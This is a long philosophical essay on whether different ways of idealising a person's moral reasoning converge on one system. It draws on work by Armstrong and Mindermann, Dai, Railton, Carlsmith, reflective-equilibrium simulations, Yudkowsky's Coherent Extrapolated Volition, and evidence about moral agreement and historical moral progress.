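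Asking people which of their own judgements are mistakes may not tell us which ideal system their moral reasoning approximates. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that views about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and that a person's views can change when somebody argues with them. They cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig as evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. If so, a person asked to choose between two idealisations of their moral reasoning might choose differently depending on what the questioner asked first.

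People nevertheless judge each other's wants and failings all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody could have derived these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's point that premises about what is never by themselves imply a conclusion about what ought to be.

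Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 reply that simplicity may be enough after all. Physicists also divide what they observe into laws of nature and initial conditions, and they could describe the same history with strange laws and strangely arranged conditions. He thought an argument like Armstrong and Mindermann's would also count against physics, where simplicity seems to work. If a person's real values and biases produce their behaviour, the shortest description of that behaviour might well include them. This is a fair challenge to the informal argument that the reasonable explanation must be long. It helps less in choosing between R and −R, because whatever makes one short makes the other almost as short.

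Other responses accept that some assumptions are necessary and look for mild ones. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a simulated person's biases from behaviour instead of having a programmer specify them. They had to assume either that the program already knew the person's values in some tasks, or that the person was close to rational. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but it relied on an approximate planner, whose errors outweighed the benefit. In the same year, Armstrong proposed starting from the mental comparisons people make when they picture two outcomes and feel that one is better, then combining these with their views about which of their preferences should count.

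The assumption that people usually pursue what they value is enough to dismiss the idea that Gita secretly favours fraud. Hardly any moral theorist would object to that assumption, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the idealisations that people actually argue about. Suppose that Gita gives to charity when her friends are watching and refuses when she is alone. She may care about the needy and give in to selfishness in private. Or she may think that her money is her own and give in to embarrassment in public. These idealisations of Gita are close to each other, since both treat her as fairly rational but sometimes acting against her values. They differ in which half of her behaviour they count as the mistake.

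The theorem considers only what a person does, but scientists could also look inside her brain. They might discover that she feels embarrassed in public and that the feeling changes her decision. That would rule out some explanations, but it wouldn't tell them whether embarrassment reminds her of what she owes other people or distorts her view of it.

### Whatever a person would say in the end

In an exchange with Dai, a commenter suggested that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could extract a definition of morality from a human brain by working out what would make the person say "that's good" or "that's bad". The simplest method would be to simulate what the person would say after hearing every possible moral argument. But the commenter thought somebody would have to decide what counts as an argument, since a hostile machine might be able to talk a person into terrible things, and that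 the simulated person might go insane from hearing so many arguments.

Dai replied that the method would fail even for someone who could not be manipulated or driven mad. Suppose we define something, "foobar", as whatever X would say about foobar after hearing every argument about it. If you are reasoning about foobar and realise that X is a simulation of you, you can conclude that anything you say will be right. You then have no reason to say one thing rather than another, or to keep thinking about it.

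The definition resembles Yudkowsky's device that computes what it would itself display, and the equation x = x, which every number satisfies. Dai's objection doesn't apply in quite the same way to someone who has only started to think, because she can be wrong now about what she would say after hearing every argument, just as she can be wrong about how she will vote next year. But once she has heard them all, the definition leaves nothing for her to be right or wrong about. If her final answer is supposed to be the standard for everyone who is still thinking, we would like her to have a reason for it.

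The commenter replied with the example of Alice, who uses "foobar" to mean the set {1, 2, 3}. Asking what Alice would say about foobar after hearing every argument gives the right set. But Alice would not accept "whatever I would say" as a definition. Even if she were disposed to say {4, 5, 6}, foobar would still be {1, 2, 3}, because that is what the word means. The description leads us to the right set only because Alice already understands the word, so replacing her understanding with the description would remove the only connection between the word and the set.

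Philosophers know this distinction from Kripke's earlier work on names. In the 1840s, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, later named Neptune. "The planet that disturbs Uranus" identifies the object the name refers to, but it isn't what the name means, since Neptune would still have been Neptune if it had never disturbed Uranus. In the same way, "what I would say after hearing every argument" might identify what moral reasoning is about without defining it.

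This reply answers the charge of circularity, but a description can only pick out something that exists. Alice already had a definite set in mind, and she still had it after every argument. Dai asked what definite thing people have in mind when they reason about morality, if it isn't whatever they would end up saying. The commenter could not offer a short definition, but thought that there must be something, because people care so much about what is right and their moral talk influences what they do. Anna's moral talk influences what she does with her money, but that doesn't show that it was about a single system before she heard the argument for multiplying.

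What a person would say after hearing every possible moral argument may depend on the order in which she hears them. The arguments have no natural order, and if there are infinitely many, nobody reaches the last one. If the order does affect where she ends up, then "what she would say after hearing every argument" doesn't identify a single view unless we also specify an order.

The commenter accepted that moral reasoning might be a kind of random walk, in which an argument permanently changes a person's intuitions, so that afterwards they are no longer talking about the same thing. Dai thought this was pretty likely for humans. He added that even if it is false, nobody had yet done the work to rule it out, and he suspected that people were too eager to reach the more comforting conclusion.

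## Would different ways of idealising a person lead to the same moral views?

Hearing every possible argument is the crudest idealisation procedure. Philosophers have described more careful ones, and some philosophers define right and wrong, or what is good for a person, by the result of such a procedure. These definitions work only if the procedure gives a single answer. If one version of it would make Anna generous and an equally good version would make her miserly, the definition implies either nothing about what she should do with her money or two opposite things.

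### Observers, advisors and rational agents

In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if every *ideal observer* would react to it with approval. An ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no favourites or personal stake in the outcome, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. If one ideal observer would approve of Anna giving away her savings and another would disapprove, giving them away is neither right nor wrong. Richard Brandt soon objected that ideal observers could disagree, because two people can grow up with very different habits of feeling and both be normal.

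In 1986, Peter Railton defined what is good for a person as what their *ideal advisor* would want them to want. The advisor is a version of that person who has full and vivid information and makes no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will upset his stomach further. His advisor does, and would want him to want clear fluids. What the advisor would drink himself is irrelevant, because he isn't ill. Railton's account of morality counts everyone's good equally, so if the advisors had no definite advice, the moral answer would be indefinite too.

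Michael Smith made a stronger claim about agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent and unified set of desires. Smith held that someone has a reason to do something only if every fully rational agent would want it done in her circumstances. If fully rational agents would not converge, there are no such reasons, and moral claims that imply them are false. Anna and Ben are a hard case for him. Both have made their concern for strangers proportional to the number of strangers, so their desires seem equally coherent. Smith needs there to be some fact they have missed, or some hidden incoherence in their desires, that would lead them to agree once they recognised it.

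### Taking in every fact

Lonnie's advisor only has to learn that milk is hard to digest, but an advisor on how to live has to know what many different lives are like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no neutral way to learn this. If she experiences the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. A year in a quiet village will feel different after twenty years as a film star than it does to someone who has only known the village. Some lives may even be impossible to experience after others, since nobody can know what it is like never to have doubted their faith while remembering a previous life as an atheist. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but Sobel doubted that anyone could recover so many memories at once and still judge them well.

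Connie Rosati added in 1995 that the effect of information depends on who receives it. A timid person and a bold one could learn the same facts about mountaineering, including how the cold feels, and still want different things. So an advisor needs a character as well as information. An advisor who shares the character of the person she is advising may be unable to appreciate lives that suit other characters, and she will be a poor judge of whether that person ought to become bolder. If her character is different, it is unclear why her preferences should count for the person.

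A defender can reply that the advisor needs only the relevant information, which is enough in Lonnie's case. But a fact or an argument is presumably relevant if it would change what the advisor wants, and whether it would can depend on what she has already taken in. The argument for dividing would make Anna a miser if she heard it first, but would have no effect if she heard it after the argument for multiplying.

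Sobel later suggested a partial remedy in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), which compares idealisation with a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The tester has the person cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order of the flavours. We could vary the order of lives or arguments in the same way. This would remove the influence of order if the person had a steady underlying preference. But if she reliably prefers whichever flavour she tastes first, varying the order will only show that she has no favourite.

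### Enoch's question

In 2005, David Enoch raised the more basic question of why a person's idealised desires should matter more than the ones she has. As Sobel explains, Enoch was criticising the view that desires make things valuable, rather than helping people detect value that exists independently. Enoch compared idealising a person with changing a watch's batteries. New batteries make a watch more reliable because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, every reading would be right, and there would be no reason to change the batteries. Likewise, someone who thinks that improved desires track value better has accepted that value exists independently of those desires.

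Another defence Enoch considered is that idealised desires may give more plausible answers than actual ones. But many theories could be built to give plausible answers, and he wanted a further reason to believe this one. David Lewis pointed out that people already try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good. Enoch replied that they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to find out. He left open the option of admitting that ordinary thinking makes this assumption and offering idealised desires as a replacement for it.

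Sobel answers that desires are directed at options, which people often misunderstand. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Information would let her desire be based on the marriage she would really have, which is a reason to idealise even if nothing has value independently of what people want. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they already believed, because hardly anyone can predict what a fully informed person would want.

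Sobel defends a theory of what is good for a person, though he thinks the defence also applies to reasons for action. I think the defence justifies giving the idealised person information.

 

It gives much less support for also making that person calmer, more empathetic or more consistent, and rival procedures are most likely to differ in additions of this kind.

### Galaxy Joe

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) criticises a view he had been inclined to accept, which he calls *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would want or endorse it after some idealisation procedure. The view is appealing because it allows people to be wrong about their own values without requiring values "out there" in the world. For example, suppose Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but doesn't know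 that the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in this way.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips!" written in one part of its program. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that this line stayed the same, but they would hardly need to idealise Clippy to learn its values, because they could read the line. People have no such line, only a tangle of wants, habits and beliefs, which idealisation is supposed to turn into something as definite as Clippy's goal. We therefore can't test an idealisation procedure by checking that it leaves a person's values unchanged, because according to the theory, the procedure determines what those values are.

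The ideal person may also be very strange. Carlsmith supposes that a fully informed version of himself, whom he calls "galaxy Joe", would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. The machines compute something Carlsmith has no concept for, which galaxy Joe says is a little like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the idealisation himself, but that doesn't tell him whether it would show him something precious or turn him into an alien.

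More familiar changes of mind raise the same doubt. Suppose that a novel reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She thinks that it would brainwash her, but after reading it she would think that it had opened her eyes. Should her ideal self have read it? It may not help to exclude any influence that, like hypnosis, could have persuaded her of anything. That test would also exclude the influence of growing up in a particular town, since people come to love whichever town they grow up in, yet few of them regard that love as brainwashing. And the test would not exclude the novel if it persuades readers only because of what it says about egoism.

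### Who chooses the procedure?

Carlsmith considers whether the facts could determine one idealisation procedure independently of the person's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who has it has nothing more to learn. It corrects mistakes like Alfred's. But idealisation is also supposed to settle conflicts between a person's values, and information may not do that. If Anna can't decide which of her two feelings to keep based on what she knows now, it is unclear why knowing everything would help. Carlsmith adds that even if someone eventually learns all the facts, reads all the novels and has all the experiences, the order could change the views she ends up with.

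He also doubts that full information always produces an authority worth obeying. Giving an ant full information would mean replacing it with something like a god, and we wouldn't expect this god to reveal what the ant had truly valued. If full information would change a human being almost as much, we need some reason to treat the human case differently.

Adding detail to the procedure doesn't help, because choosing the details requires value judgements. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgements fit together, has to decide how much simplicity is worth. Scientists value simplicity partly because it has led them to the truth, but on this theory there is no truth about value until the procedure has finished, so we can't justify copying their standards in the same way. We also have to decide whether the ideal person makes up her mind when she is calm or when she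 is passionate.

Perhaps the procedure should depend on the person's present attitudes, so that we would use her own way of balancing simplicity against intuition because it is hers. Carlsmith's main objection is that people are as divided about procedures as about everything else. Bob might design one method of settling his values in good weather and another in bad, and his view of which was more truly his might be just as changeable. The proposal also has to explain why a desire about desires should have the final say. Harriet enjoys the thought of her co-worker suffering and wishes that she didn't. Most people would give priority to the wish, but both are desires. Finally, the proposal makes a person's choice of procedure infallible, yet if she found that her favourite procedure would make her give up something she loved, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was at fault.

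The remaining option is to use the procedure that the person would choose if she were idealised. This is circular, like holding an election under whichever rules would win the best election. Requiring only that she be glad afterwards to have gone through the procedure is too weak, because somebody brainwashed into valuing only paperclips would be glad of the brainwashing. We could instead have other versions of the person check each step, say ten copies who think about it for a thousand years. Carlsmith then wonders why he should stop at ten, and who would check the copies.

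Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless she gives it that authority. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, Carlsmith replied that the friend could simply reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. Carlsmith sees idealised selves as advisors whom a person may trust to different degrees, and thinks that at some point she has to choose what to value instead of trying to discover it. He compares this to existentialism, the philosophical tradition in which people create themselves through their choices.

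One reader objected that nobody chooses which advisors to trust from a neutral position, since a person shaped by different circumstances would have trusted different advisors. Carlsmith answered that he had not meant to remove this kind of divergence, and that a person can take responsibility for a decision without first finding the one set of advisors who define the right answer.

Even so, Carlsmith's conclusion loses much of the appeal of the comparison with arithmetic. If Anna creates part of her morality by choosing to keep one feeling, her choice can't be right or wrong in the way a sum can. Carlsmith accepts that such a choice is in a sense infallible, and he hasn't fully explained how it differs from picking at random, except that the person choosing is not indifferent.

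His argument also leaves open whether acceptable procedures would lead to different moral views, which he regards as an empirical question. He guesses that a fair number of people would reach different views if their starting conditions changed slightly.

### Simulating reflective equilibrium

Computer models offer one way to study when reflection converges. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model from a short list of sentences and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. An agent has *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a set of principles chosen from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three qualities:

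- *account*, which is higher the more closely the theory's implications match the commitments;
- *systematicity*, which is higher when few principles have many implications;
- *faithfulness*, which is higher the fewer of her initial commitments the agent has dropped or reversed.

The total score is a weighted average of the three. The agent first adopts the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

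The main example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the denial of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the denial of 4, so sentences 1 and 2 cannot both be true. Beisbart and his co-authors gave account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10, and tried four starting points.

| Initial commitments | Principle in the highest-scoring state |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
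| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, not 6, 7 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 or 2 |

Three of the starting points have the same best state, including one where the agent initially accepts sentence 2 and has to give it up. The last starting point resembles the situation of Anna and Ben. Adopting sentence 1 as the principle means reversing 6 and dropping 7, adopting sentence 2 means reversing 4 and dropping 3, and the two options score equally. In the simulation, a random choice at the first step took the agent towards sentence 2, and she settled there.

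Beisbart and colleagues then ran the step-by-step adjustment process from 500 random sets of commitments. In 95% of the runs, the agent ended in a state with the highest possible score for her starting point. In another 500 runs, which used the four original starting points with varied weights, the figure was 88%. These percentages don't measure how often agents with different starting points agree, since each may have a different highest-scoring state.

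Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to study agreement. One of his examples has four sentences about killing one person to save five:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five.
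4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

The fourth sentence implies the first and third and contradicts the second. An agent who starts with the first three adopts the fourth as her principle and gives up the permission to divert the trolley. This result depends on the weights, which were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. If faithfulness had a much larger weight and the other two kept the same ratio, she would adopt the same principle but also keep the permission, although the two conflict. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may set her own. Carlsmith's problem therefore arises here too, because somebody has to choose the weights before using the model to work out what anyone ought to believe.

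Freivogel found that reflective equilibrium does not lead to a unique result, but that it does increase agreement. His main comparison used 13,000 random networks of arguments, each with two random starting points. In another test, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 networks. He considered only agents who reached a full equilibrium, a highest-scoring state in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else, so unfinished reflection could not explain their disagreement. He concluded that reflective equilibrium allows several justified views without allowing just any view.

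Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Although every agent was sure to reach an equilibrium and deliberated under many constraints, a community seldom converged on a small number of equilibria. The two findings are compatible. If two people disagree about five sentences before they reflect and about two afterwards, they have moved closer together but still disagree, and a thousand such people could hold many different views.

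None of this directly tests Dai's worry about order. In the model that Freivogel used, every argument is available from the start, and he notes that path-dependence can arise only when two adjustments score equally well and the computer picks one at random. A person who meets arguments over many years has more chances to be led astray. A contributor to a 2013 online discussion, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, suggested that someone might keep moving between views as she returned to old arguments, without ever settling. The model rules this out because each step has to preserve or improve a fixed score, but nobody has shown that human reflection works like that. The random networks also contain no moral content, so they cannot show how often real moral views would converge.

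### Planning for divergence

Four years before he compared morality with a calculator, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that idealised people would disagree. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful artificial intelligence should be designed to begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

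In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this can see that Fred wants box B. Working out what Fred would want after decades of education is much harder, and Yudkowsky named three things that can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would reject the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Galaxy Joe's machines are an extreme case of distance. If chance decides which argument Anna hears first, and that argument decides whether she becomes a giver, her extrapolated wishes about charity have a lot of spread.

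Yudkowsky wanted the system to leave people's options open where their extrapolated wishes were hard to predict, and to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant successors will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this might justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. He wanted the system to stop instead of guessing if the results were too chaotic, and he accepted that there might be nothing humanity wants in this sense.

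Yudkowsky also accepted that different reasonable definitions of what people would want could lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. This didn't trouble him much, as long as the result was a good place to live. If the first definition produced no agreement, the designers could try another, but he allowed them only about three attempts, because people who try enough definitions can get whatever answer they like. These precautions make sense for a plan of action, and he denied that the plan's output would have any moral authority. They don't fit the later comparison with multiplication so well, because two sound methods of multiplying 19 by 103 must give the same answer.

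### Verdicts that every idealisation shares

Different idealisations of a person may still agree on many things. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats or devote its resources to eating bricks, so doing these things would be a mistake for him whichever version he trusted. More generally, we can say that a verdict holds for a person if every acceptable idealisation of her gives it, fails if every one rejects it, and is otherwise open. If some verdicts are settled and others are open, her morality is *partially determinate*. Some philosophers treat vague words similarly. A man with no hair is bald wherever we reasonably draw the line, but whether a man with thinning hair is bald depends on where we draw it.

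Before Anna hears either argument, her concern is 10 for one suffering stranger and 20 for a million. Suppose she has three acceptable idealisations. The first keeps her concern for one stranger and multiplies it by the number of strangers, which gives 10 million for a million. The second keeps her concern for a million and divides it equally among them, which gives 0.00002 for one. The third keeps both of her original concerns and lets concern level off as numbers grow, with 15 for a thousand. We can use the same scale to measure what Anna would give up by helping, and assume that she should help whenever her concern is greater.

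| Verdict | Multiply | Divide | Level off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna must not hurt a stranger when nobody gains from it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| If the cost is the same, she should save a thousand strangers rather than one | Yes (10,000 against 10) | Yes (0.02 against 0.00002) | Yes (15 against 10) | Holds |
| She should accept a cost of 5 to save one stranger | Yes (10) | No (0.00002) | Yes (10) | Open |
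| She should accept a cost of 1,000 to save a million strangers | Yes (10 million) | No (20) | No (20) | Open |

Open verdicts can still be connected. If Anna should accept the cost of 1,000 to save the million, she should also accept the cost of 5 to save the one. This conditional holds in all three idealisations, although neither of its parts does. Someone who told Anna to make the large sacrifice and refuse the small one would be wrong on any acceptable idealisation.

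The result of a majority vote depends on how we count idealisations. A vote would tell Anna to accept the small cost and refuse the large one, but if we listed two slightly different versions of the idealisation that multiplies, the vote on the large cost would be tied. Such duplicates make no difference if we require unanimity. Unanimous verdicts also can't contradict each other if each idealisation is consistent, whereas majority verdicts can, as in the case of the promise that binds.

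The difficulty in applying the rule is deciding which idealisations are acceptable. Each one we add can only reduce the number of settled verdicts, and each one we exclude can only increase it. If we admitted a system that gives strangers no weight at all, neither of the first two verdicts would hold. We have good reason to exclude that system, because Anna cares about strangers in every case we have considered. If we also excluded the system that divides, the third verdict would hold, but someone like Ben would want to know why we had excluded his system. We still need a way to choose between idealisations, but it can be less exacting than before, because people can agree that a system is too far from Anna's reasoning without agreeing about which system is closest.

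*Whose expected value?* discusses the principle that a person's estimate of how much good an action will do should match her best guess about an ideal reasoner's estimate. If there is no unique ideal reasoner, her own estimates may have to be less definite too. For Anna, this could mean having no overall estimate of how much good her savings would do, even if she knew exactly how many people they would save.

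When the verdict is open, Anna still has to choose between keeping her savings and giving them away to save the million, and the rule doesn't settle which she should do. Neither choice would be a mistake about her own morality. She would make such a mistake if she could save a thousand people for the same money as one and saved the one.

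## Do moral agreement and moral progress point to a shared ideal system?

People come to agree about some moral matters, and there has been moral progress. One of the readers who argued with Dai in 2012 took both facts as evidence that people approximate a well-behaved ideal system when they reason about morality, which Dai doubted.

Dai questioned both premises. He asked which moral matters the reader had in mind. When the reader linked to an essay as a first example, Dai said he had always found it problematic and asked for others. On progress, he pointed to a draft by the LessWrong user Konkvistador. This was apparently *Public Draft On Moral progress*, which describes the moral changes of the past 250 years as "value drift". Its author likes many of the changes but does not trust the process that produced them, just as someone can be glad to have opposable thumbs without wanting evolution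 to go on shaping human beings.

Someone suggested to the draft's author that moral progress would be confirmed if, within one to four centuries, most people are vegetarian, think today's prisons were brutal and condemn today's generation for giving so little to charity. The author replied that a trend gives nobody a reason to adopt the values it leads to. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat will not be reassured to hear that her descendants will forbid it. A successful forecast would show that the trend has a steady cause, but that cause might not be better reasoning. Even steadiness is hard to judge in hindsight, because, as *Whither Moral Progress?* notes, a random walk also looks like progress when measured by where it ended up.

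The draft does allow for one kind of progress, in which people acquire more true beliefs, think about them clearly and discover that some of their values are incoherent or unreachable. This is close to approximating an ideal system, so the reader's argument depends on how much moral agreement and change came about this way.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose two people answer the same yes-or-no moral question. One hypothesis is that there is a common answer, which each of them independently finds with probability 0.8. Both find it 64% of the time and both miss it 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A rival hypothesis is that there is no common answer to find, but their shared upbringing gives each of them, independently, a 0.8 probability of saying yes. They would again agree 68% of the time, so their agreement gives us no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

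If their upbringings favour opposite answers, then under the second hypothesis they agree only when exactly one of them resists their upbringing, which happens 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If their upbringings are unrelated, and so equally likely to favour the same answer or opposite answers, they agree 50% of the time.

| | Same upbringing | Unrelated upbringings | Opposite upbringings |
|---|---|---|---|
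| Chance of agreement if both seek a common answer | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Chance of agreement if both follow their upbringing | 68% | 50% | 32% |
| Effect of agreement on the odds of a common answer | None | Multiplied by 1.36 | Multiplied by about 2.1 |

Agreement between people who started far apart is therefore the better evidence, and it accumulates across questions. If two people with unrelated upbringings agreed on ten separate questions of this kind, the odds of a common answer would rise about 22-fold. But disagreement has to count too, and if people with opposite upbringings disagree, those odds fall by about half.

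Someone's upbringing partly determines the order in which she hears moral arguments. Two people who both heard the argument for multiplying before the argument for dividing may agree that they should give their money away, even if their conclusions depend on that order. Agreement counts against Dai's doubt only if it comes from people who reached the arguments by different routes. Mathematics has plenty of this kind of agreement, since people who learned arithmetic in different countries get the same totals.

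The example leaves out a third hypothesis, that people everywhere agree because they are born with the same bias, like calculators with the same fault.

### Trolleys in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used a website in ten languages to collect 70,000 people's responses to three trolley cases: Switch, Footbridge (a version of Push), and Loop, in which a man's body on a looping sidetrack stops the trolley. In every country, participants were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch (country average 81%), less willing in Loop (72%) and least willing in Footbridge (51%).

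That is impressive agreement about which sacrifice is easier to accept, but participants could still disagree a lot about what to do. The averages for Switch and Footbridge differ by 30 points, so as few as 30% of participants may have distinguished between any of the cases. The rest could disagree about all three cases, with 51% of participants always willing to sacrifice one person and 19% never willing.

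Countries also differed considerably in how willing people were to sacrifice anyone. People were less willing where *relational mobility* was low, meaning that it was hard to replace old friends with new ones. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation between the two was 0.56 to 0.67, depending on the case. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and that losing a friend's trust is worse where friends are hard to replace. If so, social pressure affects how many people endorse the sacrifice in each case, but not how the cases rank.

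The participants were also less varied than the number of countries suggests. They had chosen to visit a popular website, and about a third of them were young, college-educated men. Members of small-scale societies presumably have less in common with those visitors. Earlier research in some of these societies found people who, unlike most people elsewhere, drew no distinction between accidental and intentional wrongs.

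Philosophers provide a different test, because they have thought about these questions for years. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran mainly among English-speaking philosophers, about 63% thought that one should divert the trolley in Switch and 13% thought that one should not. For Footbridge, 56% were against pushing and 22% were in favour. They were more divided over the theory meant to explain such verdicts. Roughly a third accepted or leaned towards each of consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, on which duties can forbid an act with the best outcome; and virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person would be like. Some respondents chose more than one theory.

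If only one of these theories is correct, most philosophers have failed to identify it, so a 0.8 probability of being right is far too high for questions at this level. But the theories might not be rivals. Derek Parfit argued in 2011 that the best versions of several moral theories coincide, as if their defenders had been climbing the same mountain from different sides. He had to revise the theories substantially to reach this conclusion, and many of their defenders do not accept the revisions.

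### Centuries of change

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that societies across the world have been converging on liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for the individual's dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but every country now prohibits slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half of all countries have since become democratic. Women gained the vote in one country after another, European governments gave up judicial torture, and the British and French empires broke up.

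Huemer gives three reasons for thinking that moral change has not been a random walk. The changes fit together as parts of one moral outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. He also rejects explanations that take one issue or country at a time. Abraham Lincoln freed slaves partly to win a war, but that doesn't explain why every other country abolished slavery too. Natural selection can't explain the speed of the change either, since racism didn't decline in the United States in the 1960s because a gene for it disappeared from the population.

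His explanation is that liberalism is correct and people are slowly discovering this. He compares this to science, where early societies held many different views about the origin of the Earth but experts in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela now agree. He thinks some people are a little less biased than their neighbours, notice an error in the prevailing view and argue for a modest reform, and the next generation can then go further. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but thought that atheists could not be trusted to keep promises. Once people accepted Locke's kind of toleration, they could more easily see that it should cover atheists too.

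This account would suit both Yudkowsky and moral realists, who think that moral truths exist independently of human minds. Either way, small corrections would be leading different societies toward the same moral judgements. But the steps would look the same if each generation of reformers simply extended whatever its society had recently come to admire. So Huemer must also assume that reformers tend to see moral matters more accurately than their opponents. He supports this by assuming that human reason can discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones.

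Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the historical record fits better with antirealism, the view that there are no such mind-independent truths. *Testing Moral Progress* raises the more basic objection that convergence means opinion becoming less varied, whereas what we have seen is opinion changing. For example, if nearly every society once accepted slavery and nearly every society now rejects it, opinion has moved a long way without becoming any less varied. Their present agreement would be good evidence if the societies had started far apart, but in that case they did not. We would still need to explain why they all moved in the same direction.

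*Testing Moral Progress* favours the explanation that growing wealth changes people's values in predictable ways. A single cause would avoid the coincidences Huemer objects to. He considers a version in which genes make people liberal when they are prosperous, and replies that the aristocrats of the past were rich, secure and thoroughly illiberal. But wealth can affect a society differently from the individuals in it. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even where rich people have about as many as their poorer neighbours. Huemer also objects that a response to living in a rich society has had no time to evolve. That seems right, but falling birth rates are presumably not an evolved response to wealth either.

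In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add two more explanations. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead if, for instance, China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Or countries may have adopted similar values because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. Britain pressed many other countries to give up the slave trade, so their decisions were not independent discoveries. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice, and the government's threats help to explain why.

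MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that progress has been as steady as it looks. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Farmed animals cannot organise protests as the suffragettes did, so whatever ended earlier injustices may not end this one. In other cases, people disagree about whether a change is progress. According to research that Awad and colleagues cite, people have become steadily more willing over recent decades to sacrifice someone in cases like Footbridge. Many consequentialists would welcome this trend and many deontologists would regret it, but neither could use it as evidence for a shared system without first assuming their own theory.

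Under the bargaining theory of Levine and her co-authors, everyone's verdicts could also change together because the right verdict depends partly on what each party could do without a deal. Women who can earn a living, or workers who can strike, have a stronger bargaining position than those who can't. People could therefore have been approximating the same well-behaved system all along, and some of what looks like the correction of old mistakes would be the right verdict for new circumstances. Few people would accept this about slavery, which they think was wrong however little power the slaves had.

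### Did arguments change people's minds?

Michael Smith thinks that fully rational agents would want the same things. He claimed that moral argument has tended to produce agreement in the past, and so expected it to resolve present disagreements between rational, informed people. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects that views can converge for reasons unrelated to rational debate, so Smith needs separate evidence that rational debate produced the past agreement.

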